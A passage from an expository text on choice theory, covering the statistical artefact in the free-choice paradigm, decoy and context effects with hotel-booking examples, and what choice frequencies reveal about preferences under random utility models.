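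### The free-choice experiments

Larger samples reduce that sort of error. For about fifty years, though, psychologists sorted options by a noisy choice and then measured how people's opinions of them had changed, which produces an error that larger samples don't reduce.

In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced what became known as the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall, which researchers call spreading. The standard explanation was that people feel cognitive dissonance, a kind of discomfort, after turning down something they like, and relieve it by deciding they never liked it that much.

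In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spreading would appear even if nobody changed their mind. They assumed that ratings are correct on average but contain some error, and that choices at least partly follow preferences. Suppose that 100 people rate two posters at 7 each. Half of them really like the first poster at 8 and the second at 6, and the other half the reverse. Each person then picks the poster they prefer. When they all rate again, the chosen posters average 8 and the rejected ones 6. The ratings have spread apart by two points although nobody's preferences changed, because the researcher now knows which poster each person liked better.

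The general argument starts with two items, i and j, where the person first rated i higher by an amount Δ.

1. If preferences are stable, the second ratings should again differ by Δ on average.
2. People who choose i like it more, relative to j, than people who choose j do.
3. The second gap therefore averages more than Δ among those who chose i, and less than Δ among those who chose j.
4. For the first group, spreading is the second gap minus Δ. For the second group, whose chosen item is j, it is Δ minus the second gap. Both are positive.

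The first step is not generally true. A large gap in the first ratings is partly error, so the second gap will tend to be smaller. If half of a typical gap is error, two items that someone first rates four points apart will on average be two points apart the next time. Nearly everyone will have chosen the higher-rated item, so the spread will be about minus two. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although they could prove it in a particular case. They accept that the paradigm is flawed, but argue that reasonable models need not predict consistent positive spreading and that the older results as a whole remain informative.

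This correction helps the older experiments less than it might seem to. When the first ratings are equal, Δ is zero and the first step holds for two items drawn from the same pool. Simulations also produce the artefact when the first ratings are close, and experimenters looked for close ratings when they wanted a difficult choice.

The same reasoning applies to choices without ratings, which is the kind of data most value learners have. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. Only 37 per cent took the rejected sticker, against 53 per cent in a control group that had made no first choice. The experimenters compared the 37 per cent with 50 and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. But stable preferences should produce a figure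 close to 33 per cent, because if a child prefers A to B, only three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C remain, and B beats C in one of them.

Chen and Risen also measured the artefact directly. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints, and later ranked them again. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, and the other half made the same choice after it. Among those who chose before the second ranking, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who chose after it, whose choice could not have affected their ranking, the prints still moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was well within chance.

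Older studies often dropped the participants who chose their lower-ranked item and compared the rest with a control group that never chose. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data this way, they found a significant effect (p = 0.046). In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came between the two rankings and 0.94 when it came after both (p = 0.06), so perhaps half of the 1.94 was real preference change.

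Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment with ten participants, each with fixed preferences over 80 items. The program added random error to these preferences to produce a first set of ratings, paired items with the same rating, made choices that tended to follow the true preferences, and then generated a second set of ratings with fresh error. Over 10,000 runs, the chosen items rose relative to the rejected ones. This spreading was not noticeable after easy choices, between an item with a high rating and one with a low rating. Dissonance theory predicts the same contrast between hard and easy choices, which helps to explain why the experiment's flaw went unnoticed for so long.

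In the simulation, the size of the artefact also depended on the noise at each stage. Error in the first rating increases it, because items with equal ratings then differ more in how much the person really likes them. Error in the choice reduces it, because the choice is then weaker evidence of which item the person likes more. Error in the second rating makes it harder to detect. A treatment that makes people tired or distracted could therefore change the amount of spreading without affecting any process of preference change. Cultures or personality types could also differ in spreading just because one group gives noisier answers than the other.

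### Corrected designs and what they found

One way to remove the artefact is to make the choice carry no information about preferences. In a 2010 study that Izuma and Murayama review, participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. They later rated the destinations they thought they had chosen higher, and showed no such change when a computer made the choice. Johansson et al. (2013) let people choose between photographs of faces and then misled them about which face they had picked. Participants later chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive.

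Chen and Risen's control puts the choice after both ratings. The artefact then appears in both groups, and the researcher can subtract it if the choice is equally noisy in both. A third design pairs each of the two items of interest with a different rival, so that one is likely to win and the other to lose. People never choose directly between the two. Izuma and Murayama object that these choices still reveal something about the two items, especially if the researcher discards the cases in which the expected winner lost. An analysis that kept every case still found a change in preferences.

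The corrected studies show a smaller effect than the older ones. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of d = 0.26, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier review of uncorrected studies had found 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It reports d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that selective publication explained the result. Some corrections may leave part of the artefact in, but it would have to be a large part to account for an effect of that size, so choosing probably does change how people rate things.

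It is less clear whether making a choice changes what people later choose when money is at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested this with lotteries in a preregistered online experiment. Each participant first made eight choices between a target lottery and an alternative that was plainly worse or plainly better, for instance because it paid 20 pence less or more. The kind of alternative a participant saw was random, so people who wanted more money in effect chose or rejected the targets at random. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, and played out one of their choices for real.

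The 586 people in the main analysis picked the target on average 6.05 times out of eight if they had previously chosen it and 6.02 times if they had previously rejected it (p = 0.37). The experimenters had calculated that they needed 650 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, but they fell short because more people than expected failed to choose the better lottery in the first stage. Four of the eight pairs were so easy that at least 86 per cent of people in both groups picked the target, which left little room for an increase. In the four harder pairs, the groups differed by at most three percentage points.

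This result does not contradict the meta-analysis. Someone who turns down an obviously worse lottery gives up nothing, so the choice should cause little dissonance, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe the effect of real trade-offs on economic choices as unresolved. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports contrary evidence from people who made a series of choices from a limited set of snacks. The best predictions of their later choices came from assuming that a snack gains value each time someone picks it and loses value each time someone passes it over. A taste that drifted during the session for some other reason could produce a similar pattern.

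Researchers also disagree about what the remaining effect is. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, accept that noise can produce spreading, but cite an analysis that ran the data from several experiments backwards, from the second ratings to the first. If spreading were only an artefact, the direction should make no difference, but the second ratings contained more information about the choice than the first did. Lee and Pezzulo suggest that people consider new things when a choice is hard. Someone may rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally for taste, then think about health to decide between them, and still have health in mind when rating them again. On that account, the person has weighed the options more fully, and it is debatable whether her preference has changed or she has only worked out what it was. Charles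 Plott's hypothesis about discovered preferences would fit the second description better.

To count as a lasting preference change, the effect would also have to persist, and there is little evidence that it does. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023), some of the 178 participants rated two snacks side by side while deciding between them. The ratings moved apart before the participants reported a choice, then moved part of the way back by the final rating task, which followed immediately. An earlier study asked people to rate the items again after three years. Izuma and Murayama note that it reported no significant difference between the items people had chosen at the start and those they chose only after the final rating, and that after three years the two sets of choices may not have been equally noisy.

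## Attraction, compromise and similarity effects

Both noise and the other options on the menu can make stable preferences look as if they have shifted. Researchers in psychology and marketing have concentrated on three menu effects. In each, a third option changes how people choose between the first two. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues complain that researchers define these effects in conflicting ways. The definitions matter because, under some of them, an effect rules out every random utility model with fixed preferences, while under others it rules out only the Luce model.

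### Three hotels that could favour X

Suppose hotel X costs $80 a night and is 40 minutes from the centre, while Y costs $160 and is 10 minutes away. Adding any one of the hotels below to the site might shift bookings from Y towards X.

| Added hotel | Price | Minutes from centre | How it relates to X and Y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $95 | 40 | Costs more than X and is no closer | Attraction |
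| W | $40 | 60 | Leaves X in the middle | Compromise |
| S | $165 | 9 | Almost a copy of Y | Similarity |

D, the decoy from the earlier example, is plainly worse than X. It is not plainly worse than Y, because it is cheaper than Y. If D makes X more popular, that is the attraction effect. W makes X the middle option instead of the cheapest, so a gain for X would be the compromise effect. S should take bookings mostly from Y, as the blue bus took passengers from the red one. X would then gain relative to Y, which is the similarity effect.

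The similarity and attraction effects can work in opposite directions. D is both similar to X and worse than it, so the similarity effect would reduce X's bookings, while the attraction effect would increase them. Davis-Stober and colleagues therefore distinguish between claiming that an effect can occur and predicting that it will. When Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the attraction effect in 1982, they claimed only that it can occur.

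### Weak and strong forms

Write d for whichever hotel the site adds. In the weak form of each effect, the odds of X against Y rise:

P(X | {X, Y, d}) / P(Y | {X, Y, d}) > P(X | {X, Y}) / P(Y | {X, Y}).

In the strong form, X's own share rises:

P(X | {X, Y, d}) > P(X | {X, Y}).

The strong form implies the weak one, since Y's share has to fall if X's share rises. Many recent experiments use another weak form, which compares two menus of three. One menu contains an option d_X that should help X, and the other contains an option d_Y that should help Y. The effect occurs if

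P(X | {X, Y, d_X}) > P(X | {X, Y, d_Y}) and P(Y | {X, Y, d_X}) < P(Y | {X, Y, d_Y}).

| Form | Luce model | Random utility model |
|---|---|---|
| The odds shift when the site adds an option | Impossible | Possible |
| The shares differ between two decoys | Impossible | Possible, within limits |
| X's share rises when the site adds an option | Impossible | Impossible |

All three forms contradict independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between X and Y stay the same whatever else is on offer. Only the last, the strong form, also contradicts regularity. The hotel bookings in January and June, where X went from 50 to 60 per cent, had the strong form. Huber, Payne and Puto used the strong form to define the attraction effect, and Itamar Simonson used it to define the compromise effect in 1989. Amos Tversky defined the similarity effect in 1972 as a shift in the odds, and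 he and Simonson later gave the compromise effect a weak definition as well.

A random utility model can produce a weak compromise effect as well as the similarity effect in the bus example. Suppose a quarter of travellers hold each of these rankings: X, W, Y; X, Y, W; W, Y, X; and Y, W, X. When only two hotels are on offer, each gets half the bookings. When all three are on offer, X gets half and the others get a quarter each. Adding W raises the odds of X against Y from 1:1 to 2:1, although nobody's ranking depends on the menu.

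Those rankings are peculiar because half the travellers put the middle hotel last. Someone whose favourite is the cheap, distant W would normally choose X over Y if W were full. In 1993 Tversky and Simonson proved that a random utility model cannot produce the compromise effect if people who like W best are at least as likely as everyone else to prefer X to Y. When the site adds W, these people switch to it, and the remaining travellers are no more likely to prefer X to Y than the whole group was. So even a weak compromise effect is hard to explain with fixed preferences unless some travellers have odd tastes.

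Regularity also limits how much X's share can differ between the menu with d_X and the menu with d_Y. Adding d_X cannot raise X's share. Adding d_Y can lower X's share by at most d_Y's own share, because it cannot raise Y's. X's share with d_X can therefore exceed its share with d_Y by no more than the share of d_Y. If hardly anybody picks the decoys, a large gap contradicts every random utility model.

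Pooling choices from different people can produce a similarity effect that none of them shows individually. Suppose one traveller books Y over X 80 per cent of the time and another books X over Y 80 per cent of the time. Both follow the Luce model exactly and give S the same weight as Y. When the site adds S, the first traveller's probabilities become 1/9 for X and 4/9 for each of the others, while the second's become 2/3 for X and 1/6 for each of the others. On average, X now gets 39 per cent of bookings and Y gets 31 per cent, whereas each got 50 per cent before S was added.

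Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the reverse can also happen, with two people's weak effects averaging out to none. The strong form is more dependable because if the new option raises nobody's probability of choosing X, it cannot raise the average. This holds only if the same mix of people sees both menus.

### How reliable attraction is

Huber, Payne and Puto tested the effect on consumer goods, sometimes by comparing separate groups and sometimes by giving the same people both menus. A decoy worked best when it was worse than its target, the option it should favour, on the attribute where the target was already weak. It did very little when it was worse on the attribute where the target was strong. D is a decoy of this second kind, because it matches X on distance and is worse on price, where X is strong. A hotel at X's price but 50 minutes from the centre would be a better candidate.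 Given this evidence, one should hesitate to attribute a rise of ten points to D.

Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the same order of strength among kinds of decoy when the options were black rectangles. Their 53 students saw three rectangles and picked the one with the largest area, over 720 trials. Height and width replaced price and quality. The two main rectangles, one tall and one wide, had equal areas, and the decoy was a slightly smaller version of one of them. With the strongest kind of decoy, each main rectangle's share was about 10 points higher when the decoy resembled it than when the decoy resembled its rival. Regularity allows a gap no larger than the decoy's own share, which was only 3 or 4 per cent. With the weakest kind, the difference between the two main rectangles was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

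Two further experiments used the same task to test the similarity and compromise effects. The similarity effect was clear (p = 0.006) and appeared in 69 per cent of 62 students. The compromise effect was less certain (p = 0.054) and appeared in 66 per cent of 59 students. No one received feedback or payment for accuracy in any of the three experiments.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubted that the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. Most demonstrations describe every option by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. They ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise recognise what they were choosing, and none showed a significant attraction effect. Some decoys seemed to put people off the option they resembled. When people tasted cherry and grape drinks, 53 per cent chose grape, but only 39 per cent did so when a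 watered-down grape drink was also on offer (p = 0.06). Adding a spring water with an unappetising name cut the share of another spring water from 70 to 52 per cent, a statistically significant drop.

They then varied only how they presented the options. People chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516, with or without a decoy offering a 23 per cent chance of $507.

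| Choice | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

In a larger version of the television study, with 4,033 web users, the target's raw share did not rise even with numerical ratings. It was 29 per cent without the decoy and 28 per cent with it, and 16 per cent of people picked the decoy. An attraction effect appeared only after the researchers assumed that the people who picked the decoy had clicked at random and subtracted an equal number of choices from each of the other options.

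Across their studies, Frederick and colleagues found an attraction effect in four of five cases where every attribute was a number, in two of five where numbers came with pictures or words, and in none of the other 27. They also failed to reproduce several published results, including the one with rectangles and the best-known example in popular writing. In that example, from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, a decoy raised the target's share from 32 to 84 per cent. In the same year, Yang and Lynn tested 91 scenarios and found a significant effect in 12 per cent of them.

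Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 with a list of conditions for a fair test. One was that people should start with no clear preference between the two main options. This is reasonable, since a decoy is unlikely to change a choice that someone has already settled, but it also means that the effect applies less widely than its reputation suggests. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019), in *Fast then Slow*, cite a later experiment by Trendl and colleagues that met all the conditions with real consumer products and still found no effect.

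However, numbers cannot be the whole explanation. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, Brendl and colleagues (2022) agree that the attraction effect has rarely appeared with real objects or pictures of them, but find this puzzling because animals, which cannot read numerals, also show the effect.

The effect also appears when people choose for real money, though it may be smaller than earlier studies suggested. In *The attraction effect and its explanations*, Castillo (2017) had 207 people in Nottingham make 28 choices between gambles, one of which they then played with dice for money. A typical choice was between an 80 per cent chance of £7 and a 55 per cent chance of £12.50, with a 75 per cent chance of £6 as a decoy for the first. Each person faced the same pair twice, once with a decoy for each gamble. The share of people who switched in the direction the decoys favoured,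 minus the share who switched the other way, averaged 7.2 percentage points, compared with 24.1 in an earlier paid experiment by Kaisa Herne.

Castillo also tested the strong form. A decoy raised the safer gamble's share of choices by 5.3 percentage points, mostly because of a single set of gambles. It raised the riskier gamble's share by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. About half the participants chose the same way nearly every time, whatever the decoy. People also varied widely in *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, where the change in the target's share across 16 participants ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 22.

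Other researchers have studied the three effects together. In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice* (2020), Tsvetomira Dumbalska and colleagues had a large group of people choose, with money at stake, between assets that differed in price and quality. They varied the third option's price and quality across the full range and measured how it shifted choices between the other two at each position. The shifts followed a regular pattern that extended well beyond the three classic positions. The pattern could be reproduced by a single rule, that people perceive differences in price or quality between options as larger than they are. On this view the three effects are special cases of one process, which would fit how they correlate across people. Those who show the attraction effect tend to show the compromise effect too, but a weak or reversed similarity effect. *Combinations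 of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* likewise found that decoys shifted preference at every position it tested.

These effects do not imply that people violate regularity most of the time. Davis-Stober and colleagues mention an experiment in which 141 people chose from every possible menu of a fixed set of options, and only four people's choices gave strong evidence against random utility. Researchers who study the attraction effect choose menus that are likely to produce it, and an ordinary website may seldom show such menus.

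### A field experiment on subscriptions

Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, looked for the attraction effect among people spending their own money. They used a Japanese platform where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. Some artists offer a decoy plan, which costs more than an existing plan but offers nothing extra. From 8,578 artists with two ordinary plans and no decoy, the researchers randomly chose 7,584 and emailed them to suggest adding one. Only 4.4 per cent of those emailed did so, compared with 0.9 per cent of the rest.

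To estimate the effect of a decoy plan, Kato and colleagues compared everyone who got the email with everyone who did not, and attributed the whole difference to the extra 3.5 per cent who added a plan. The estimate for sales was 5.43 on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.054). For artists with middling sales it was 5.75 (p = 0.005), which they describe as a rise of about 5.7 per cent. But on a natural logarithmic scale, 5.75 means that sales grew more than 300-fold, which a worthless extra plan can't have caused. The email may have spurred many artists to do other things that raised sales, such as posting more work, or the groups may have differed by chance.

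An attraction effect would have moved fans from the cheaper ordinary plan to the more expensive one, raising the average price they paid for those two plans, so more sales would not demonstrate it. There was no clear sign of an increase in this average across all artists (p = 0.32), and the evidence was marginal among the middling group (p = 0.049). An analysis without random assignment gave more favourable results, but artists who decide to add a decoy may differ from others in many ways. The experiment leaves open whether decoys influence paying customers on this platform.

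### What happens when people have time to revise

An attraction effect might fade while the person is still looking at the menu. Gaudeul and Crosetto tested this in *Fast, Then Slow* (2023) with 111 people in Grenoble, who had to buy petrol as cheaply as possible. Each offer showed a quantity and a total price, so finding the best one took some mental arithmetic. The decoy offered the same quantity as the target at a higher price.

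Participants had 20 seconds for each menu and could change their choice as often as they liked. Afterwards the computer drew one of those seconds at random and paid them according to the choice they held at that moment. Anyone who had not yet chosen by then got a random offer. Participants therefore had a reason to choose a decent option early and switch if they found a better one.

The target's lead over its competitor rose to about 25 percentage points in the first few seconds and fell almost to zero by the end, mostly because people changed their minds. In the 2019 version of the study, which expressed the bias as a price, people chose after 4 seconds as if the competitor cost 24 per cent more than it did. This mark-up fell to 6 per cent after 8 seconds, 4 per cent after 12 and 1 per cent after 20. But when the target and competitor were equally good value, a mark-up of 8 per cent remained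 at the end, presumably because further arithmetic gave people no reason to switch.

In a second experiment, with 198 people, nearly all non-students, the attraction effect fell to about a third of its peak. The similarity effect was very small, and the compromise effect was reversed, with people favouring the extreme offers early on.

The early peak may be partly due to the payment rule. Clicking on the target is a quick way to avoid being given the decoy, so the experiment rewards a hasty choice that people might not make in a shop. The researchers accept this, but point out that many participants didn't behave that way. They estimated in 2019 that 18 per cent compared prices from the start and ignored the decoy. A more serious limitation is that the task had a correct answer. Someone comparing petrol offers can find out that she chose wrongly, but there may be no correct choice between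 a cheap hotel and a central one.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. When researchers set deadlines of one to eight seconds, the attraction effect grew as people had more time. The two patterns are compatible if people need a few seconds to notice that the decoy is worse than the target, and longer to compare the target with its competitor. But a study without deadlines also found a larger attraction effect in people's slower decisions, so it is uncertain whether reflection removes the effect when the choice is a matter of taste.

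A decoy that works for only ten seconds can still affect every booking if travellers usually decide within ten seconds. X's lead would then last for months, as long as D stayed on the page, and a chart of monthly bookings would look just like a lasting change in preferences. The time people have to choose must therefore also match between dates. If the site lists the same three hotels in January and June but adds a countdown clock in between, attraction may grow and X may gain even though nobody ranks it higher.

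### Three explanations, and what each predicts once the decoy is gone

Suppose the site now removes D, and a traveller who has seen D chooses between X and Y again. Whether X keeps its lead depends on why D helped X.

One explanation is that D and X draw the traveller's attention first because they are easy to compare. She sees that X is better, which gives her a reason to book it. Simonson found in 1989 that the attraction effect was stronger when people had to justify their choices, which fits this account. Without D, nothing singles X out, so she should split her bookings evenly again from the next choice onwards.

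Another explanation is that people judge each option's attributes against those of the other options on the menu. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars but $7,000 between the second and third, so the third makes the second look like a bargain. A decoy can also widen an attribute's range, which makes differences within that range seem smaller. When the list includes a hotel 50 minutes out, the 30-minute difference between X and Y may seem less important.

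Castillo tested the idea of a stretched scale and found little support for it. Decoys that stretched the scale twice as far did not produce more attraction. When he changed these decoys so that both gambles were better than them, attraction disappeared, as the attention account predicts. But one version of the changed decoys had the opposite effect, which neither account predicts.

If the menu sets the scale, removing D should restore the old scale and the even split, though this might take a moment. In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, people studied three gambles for eight seconds, then one disappeared and they had two seconds to choose between the others. They still showed an attraction effect, which suggests that a decoy can influence a choice after it has left the screen. But they had formed their opinions while the decoy was there, so the result is weak evidence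 about their next choice.

The third explanation is that the traveller learns something from the menu. Paulo Natenzon developed this explanation in *Random Choice and Learning* (2019). In his model a person has stable preferences but does not know exactly how much she would like each option. She starts with the same expectation for all of them, gathers noisy impressions and chooses whichever seems best so far. Similar options are easier to compare, because her errors about them tend to go in the same direction.

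If she knows only that X is one unit better than D, and she started by expecting all three hotels to be worth 0, her best estimates are +½ for X and −½ for D, because the gap could equally mean that X is good or that D is bad. She has learned nothing about Y, so her estimate for it stays at 0 and she books X. This is a sensible use of the evidence, although it violates regularity.

As she learns about the hotels themselves, what she infers from D matters less. The table shows how often she would choose X in a simple version of the model, in which she can always tell that X beats D by exactly one unit. One unit is also the standard deviation of hotel values in her prior expectations and of the error in a single impression.

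| Impressions of each hotel | X and Y equally good: without D | With D | Y better by 0.2: without D | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 44% | 65% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 50% | 53% | 8% | 9% |

The model predicts that the attraction effect shrinks with experience and lasts longest when the two main hotels are equally good, which is roughly what Gaudeul and Crosetto found with petrol. The model also fits the finding that the effect weakens when people know the brands. It fits less easily with choices between gambles where the experimenter states all the odds and prizes, because the person would have to be unsure how much she values a gamble she fully understands.

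| Explanation | After the site removes D | For someone who already knows X and Y well |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | X loses its lead at the next choice | D can still help X |
| Comparison of attributes | X loses its lead once she judges the attributes afresh | D can still help X |
| Inference from the menu | X keeps some of its lead until she learns more | D has little effect |

If the last explanation is right, removing the decoy may not be enough to identify a menu effect. A traveller who concluded from D that X was good value may keep booking X after D is gone, so her choices from the two-hotel menu will differ from those she made before she saw D. Her opinion of X has changed but her tastes have not, as with the traveller who read about the nightclub. An auditor could check this by giving her plenty of information about both hotels before she chooses. If the inference from D was the only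 cause, X's lead should then disappear.

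## What choice frequencies reveal about preferences

Even a perfect record of bookings would leave some of these questions open. Suppose a site knows exactly how often people choose each hotel from every possible menu, with no sampling error, but not who made each booking. Suppose also that the menus people see are unrelated to their tastes. Standard theory assumes this, as *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out. If every traveller chooses by a ranking, what can the site learn from the frequencies about how many travellers hold each ranking?

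With three options, they reveal everything. Take the train, the red bus and the blue bus. Some commuters choose the red bus when only buses are running but not when the train is running too. They must rank the train first, the red bus second and the blue bus last, so their share is

P(red | {red, blue}) − P(red | {train, red, blue}) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

Similar subtractions give the shares of the other five rankings. With four or more options, subtraction still reveals a lot about the shares, but it is no longer enough to determine all of them.

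### The Block-Marschak inequalities

Henry Block and Jacob Marschak worked out the general form of this subtraction in 1959. For an option x on a menu A, let

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P(x | B),

where the sum runs over every menu B that includes all of A, and |B∖A| is the number of extra options in B. The sign is plus if that number is even and minus if it is odd. With four hotels W, X, Y and Z, for example,

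q(X, {X, Y}) = P(X | {X, Y}) − P(X | {X, Y, Z}) − P(X | {W, X, Y}) + P(X | {W, X, Y, Z}).

The formula starts with the travellers who choose X over Y, then subtracts those who still choose X when Z joins the menu and those who still choose X when W joins. The last term adds back the travellers who still choose X when both join, because the formula subtracted them twice. The result is the share of travellers who rank X above Y but below both Z and W. In general, q(x, A) is the share of people who rank x above the rest of A and below everything outside A.

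A share of people cannot be negative, so every random utility model satisfies

q(x, A) ≥ 0 for every menu A and every option x in it.

These are the Block-Marschak inequalities. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if all the inequalities hold, some distribution of rankings produces the frequencies. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) uses the same quantities to study choices that depend on how a seller frames the options.

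When A leaves out one option, the inequality is regularity. In the example with the decoy D, q(X, {X, Y}) is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, so minus 10 per cent of travellers would have to rank D above X and X above Y. With more options, the inequalities are stricter than regularity. Suppose X gets 50 per cent of bookings against Y, and 40 per cent once the site adds either Z or W. If the site adds both, X should keep at least 30 per cent, because only 10 per cent of travellers would leave X for Z and only 10 per cent for W. A fall to 20 per cent would be consistent with regularity, since no hotel's share rose when the menu grew. But q(X, {X, Y}) would be 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1, so no fixed distribution of rankings could produce that fall.

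Falmagne's theorem requires choices from every menu, and ten hotels make 1,013 menus of two or more. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works with fewer menus, but *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) notes that it generally involves infinitely many inequalities, many of them redundant. If the data contain only pairs, there appears to be no manageable test. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) attributes this to a related problem being NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly when there are many options.

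### Fishburn's example

Falmagne also showed that two distributions of rankings produce the same frequencies in every menu exactly when they agree on every q(x, A). So for each hotel, the frequencies reveal how often any particular set of rivals ranks above it. They do not always reveal how those rivals are ordered among themselves, or how the hotels below are ordered in the same traveller's ranking.

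Peter Fishburn gave an example in 1998 with four options. Suppose a is a quiet hotel in the centre, b a lively one in the centre, c a quiet one in the suburbs and d a lively one in the suburbs, and all travellers prefer the centre. In a population of fixed-taste travellers, half want quiet in both places and half want nightlife in both, so their rankings are abcd and badc. In a population of split-taste travellers, half want quiet in the centre but nightlife in the suburbs, and half want the reverse, so their rankings are abdc and bacd.

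Both populations produce the same choice frequencies on every menu. Whenever a and b are both available, each gets half the bookings. If only one of them is available, it gets every booking. If neither is, c and d get half each. An analyst can tell the two populations apart by following the same people across two menus.

| Choice | Fixed tastes (abcd, badc) | Split tastes (abdc, bacd) |
|---|---|---|
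| a from {a, b} | 50% | 50% |
| c from {c, d} | 50% | 50% |
| Both a from {a, b} and c from {c, d} | 50% | 0% |
| Both a from {a, b} and d from {c, d} | 0% | 50% |

Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, describe this as a familiar problem in statistics. Knowing how two quantities are distributed separately does not tell us how they are distributed jointly. We can infer from the frequencies that half of all travellers prefer a to b and half prefer c to d, but the share with both preferences could be anything from none to half.

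A site that only forecasts bookings can ignore the difference. It matters if the central hotels are full and the site has to suggest an alternative to a traveller who usually books *a*. A fixed-taste traveller would want *c* and a split-taste traveller would want *d*.

Stable choice frequencies are weak evidence of stable preferences. If every fixed-taste traveller reversed her ranking of c and d between January and June, the population would become a split-taste one, and no frequency on any menu would change even though everyone's preferences had. Frequencies can also stay the same with only two hotels, if everyone who preferred X comes to prefer Y and an equal number switch from Y to X. A shift in the true frequencies on a fixed menu does show that the distribution of rankings has changed, provided that the same people are choosing and that random utility is the right model.

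Tracking individuals distinguishes the two populations in Fishburn's example because each traveller keeps the same ranking for both choices. If everyone drew a new ranking before each choice, a quarter of the travellers in either population would pick a and then c. The same fraction would do so in a population split evenly among all four rankings, with each person keeping theirs. To distinguish redrawn rankings from steady ones, the site could offer {a, b} twice. People with steady rankings would always repeat their choice, while people who redraw would repeat it half the time.

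### How often the distribution is unique

Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, worked out exactly when the frequencies determine the distribution. They fail to do so if some people hold each of two rankings that

- put the same group of options at the top, in different orders, and
- put the remaining options in different orders too.

These people can then swap the lower parts of their rankings without changing any frequency. For example, abcd and badc become abdc and bacd. Caradonna and Turansick proved that any two distributions with the same frequencies differ by a series of such swaps. In a later paper, *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (2026), they extended the result to models of limited rationality and of choice over time.

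The distribution is unique if no such pair of rankings exists. Turansick proved that choice frequencies identify which rankings people hold only when they also identify the share of people with each one, so if such a pair does exist, the site can't determine either from the frequencies.

With four or more options, choice frequencies that fit the Luce model never determine how many people hold each ranking, because the model gives every ranking some probability. For four equally popular options, it gives each of the 24 rankings probability 1/24. If everyone with the ranking abcd switched to abdc, and everyone with badc switched to bacd, the choice frequencies would stay the same and still fit the model perfectly, although nobody would hold abcd any more. The Luce weights describe only these frequencies, which many different populations could produce.

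An analyst can ensure that choice frequencies fit at most one distribution over rankings by ruling out some rankings in advance, but usually has to rule out most of them. Chambers and Turansick proved in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that with n options, an identified model can allow at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identified model can allow |
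|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

One well-known restriction, called single crossing, assumes that people can be ordered in a line along which the ranking of any two options changes at most once, and only in a direction fixed beforehand. If the line runs from nightlife lovers to quiet lovers, for example, a may move above b and c may move above d, but never the reverse. Under this assumption, the travellers in Fishburn's example must have fixed tastes. If the analyst assumes instead that d moves above c as a moves above b, the travellers must have split tastes. Each assumption gives a unique answer from the same bookings, so the answer depends on the analyst's view of how tastes go together. Relying on that view may be reasonable for quiet and noise, where most of us would guess that tastes carry over from the centre to the suburbs. It would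 be much harder to defend for a catalogue of songs.

### Choices between lotteries

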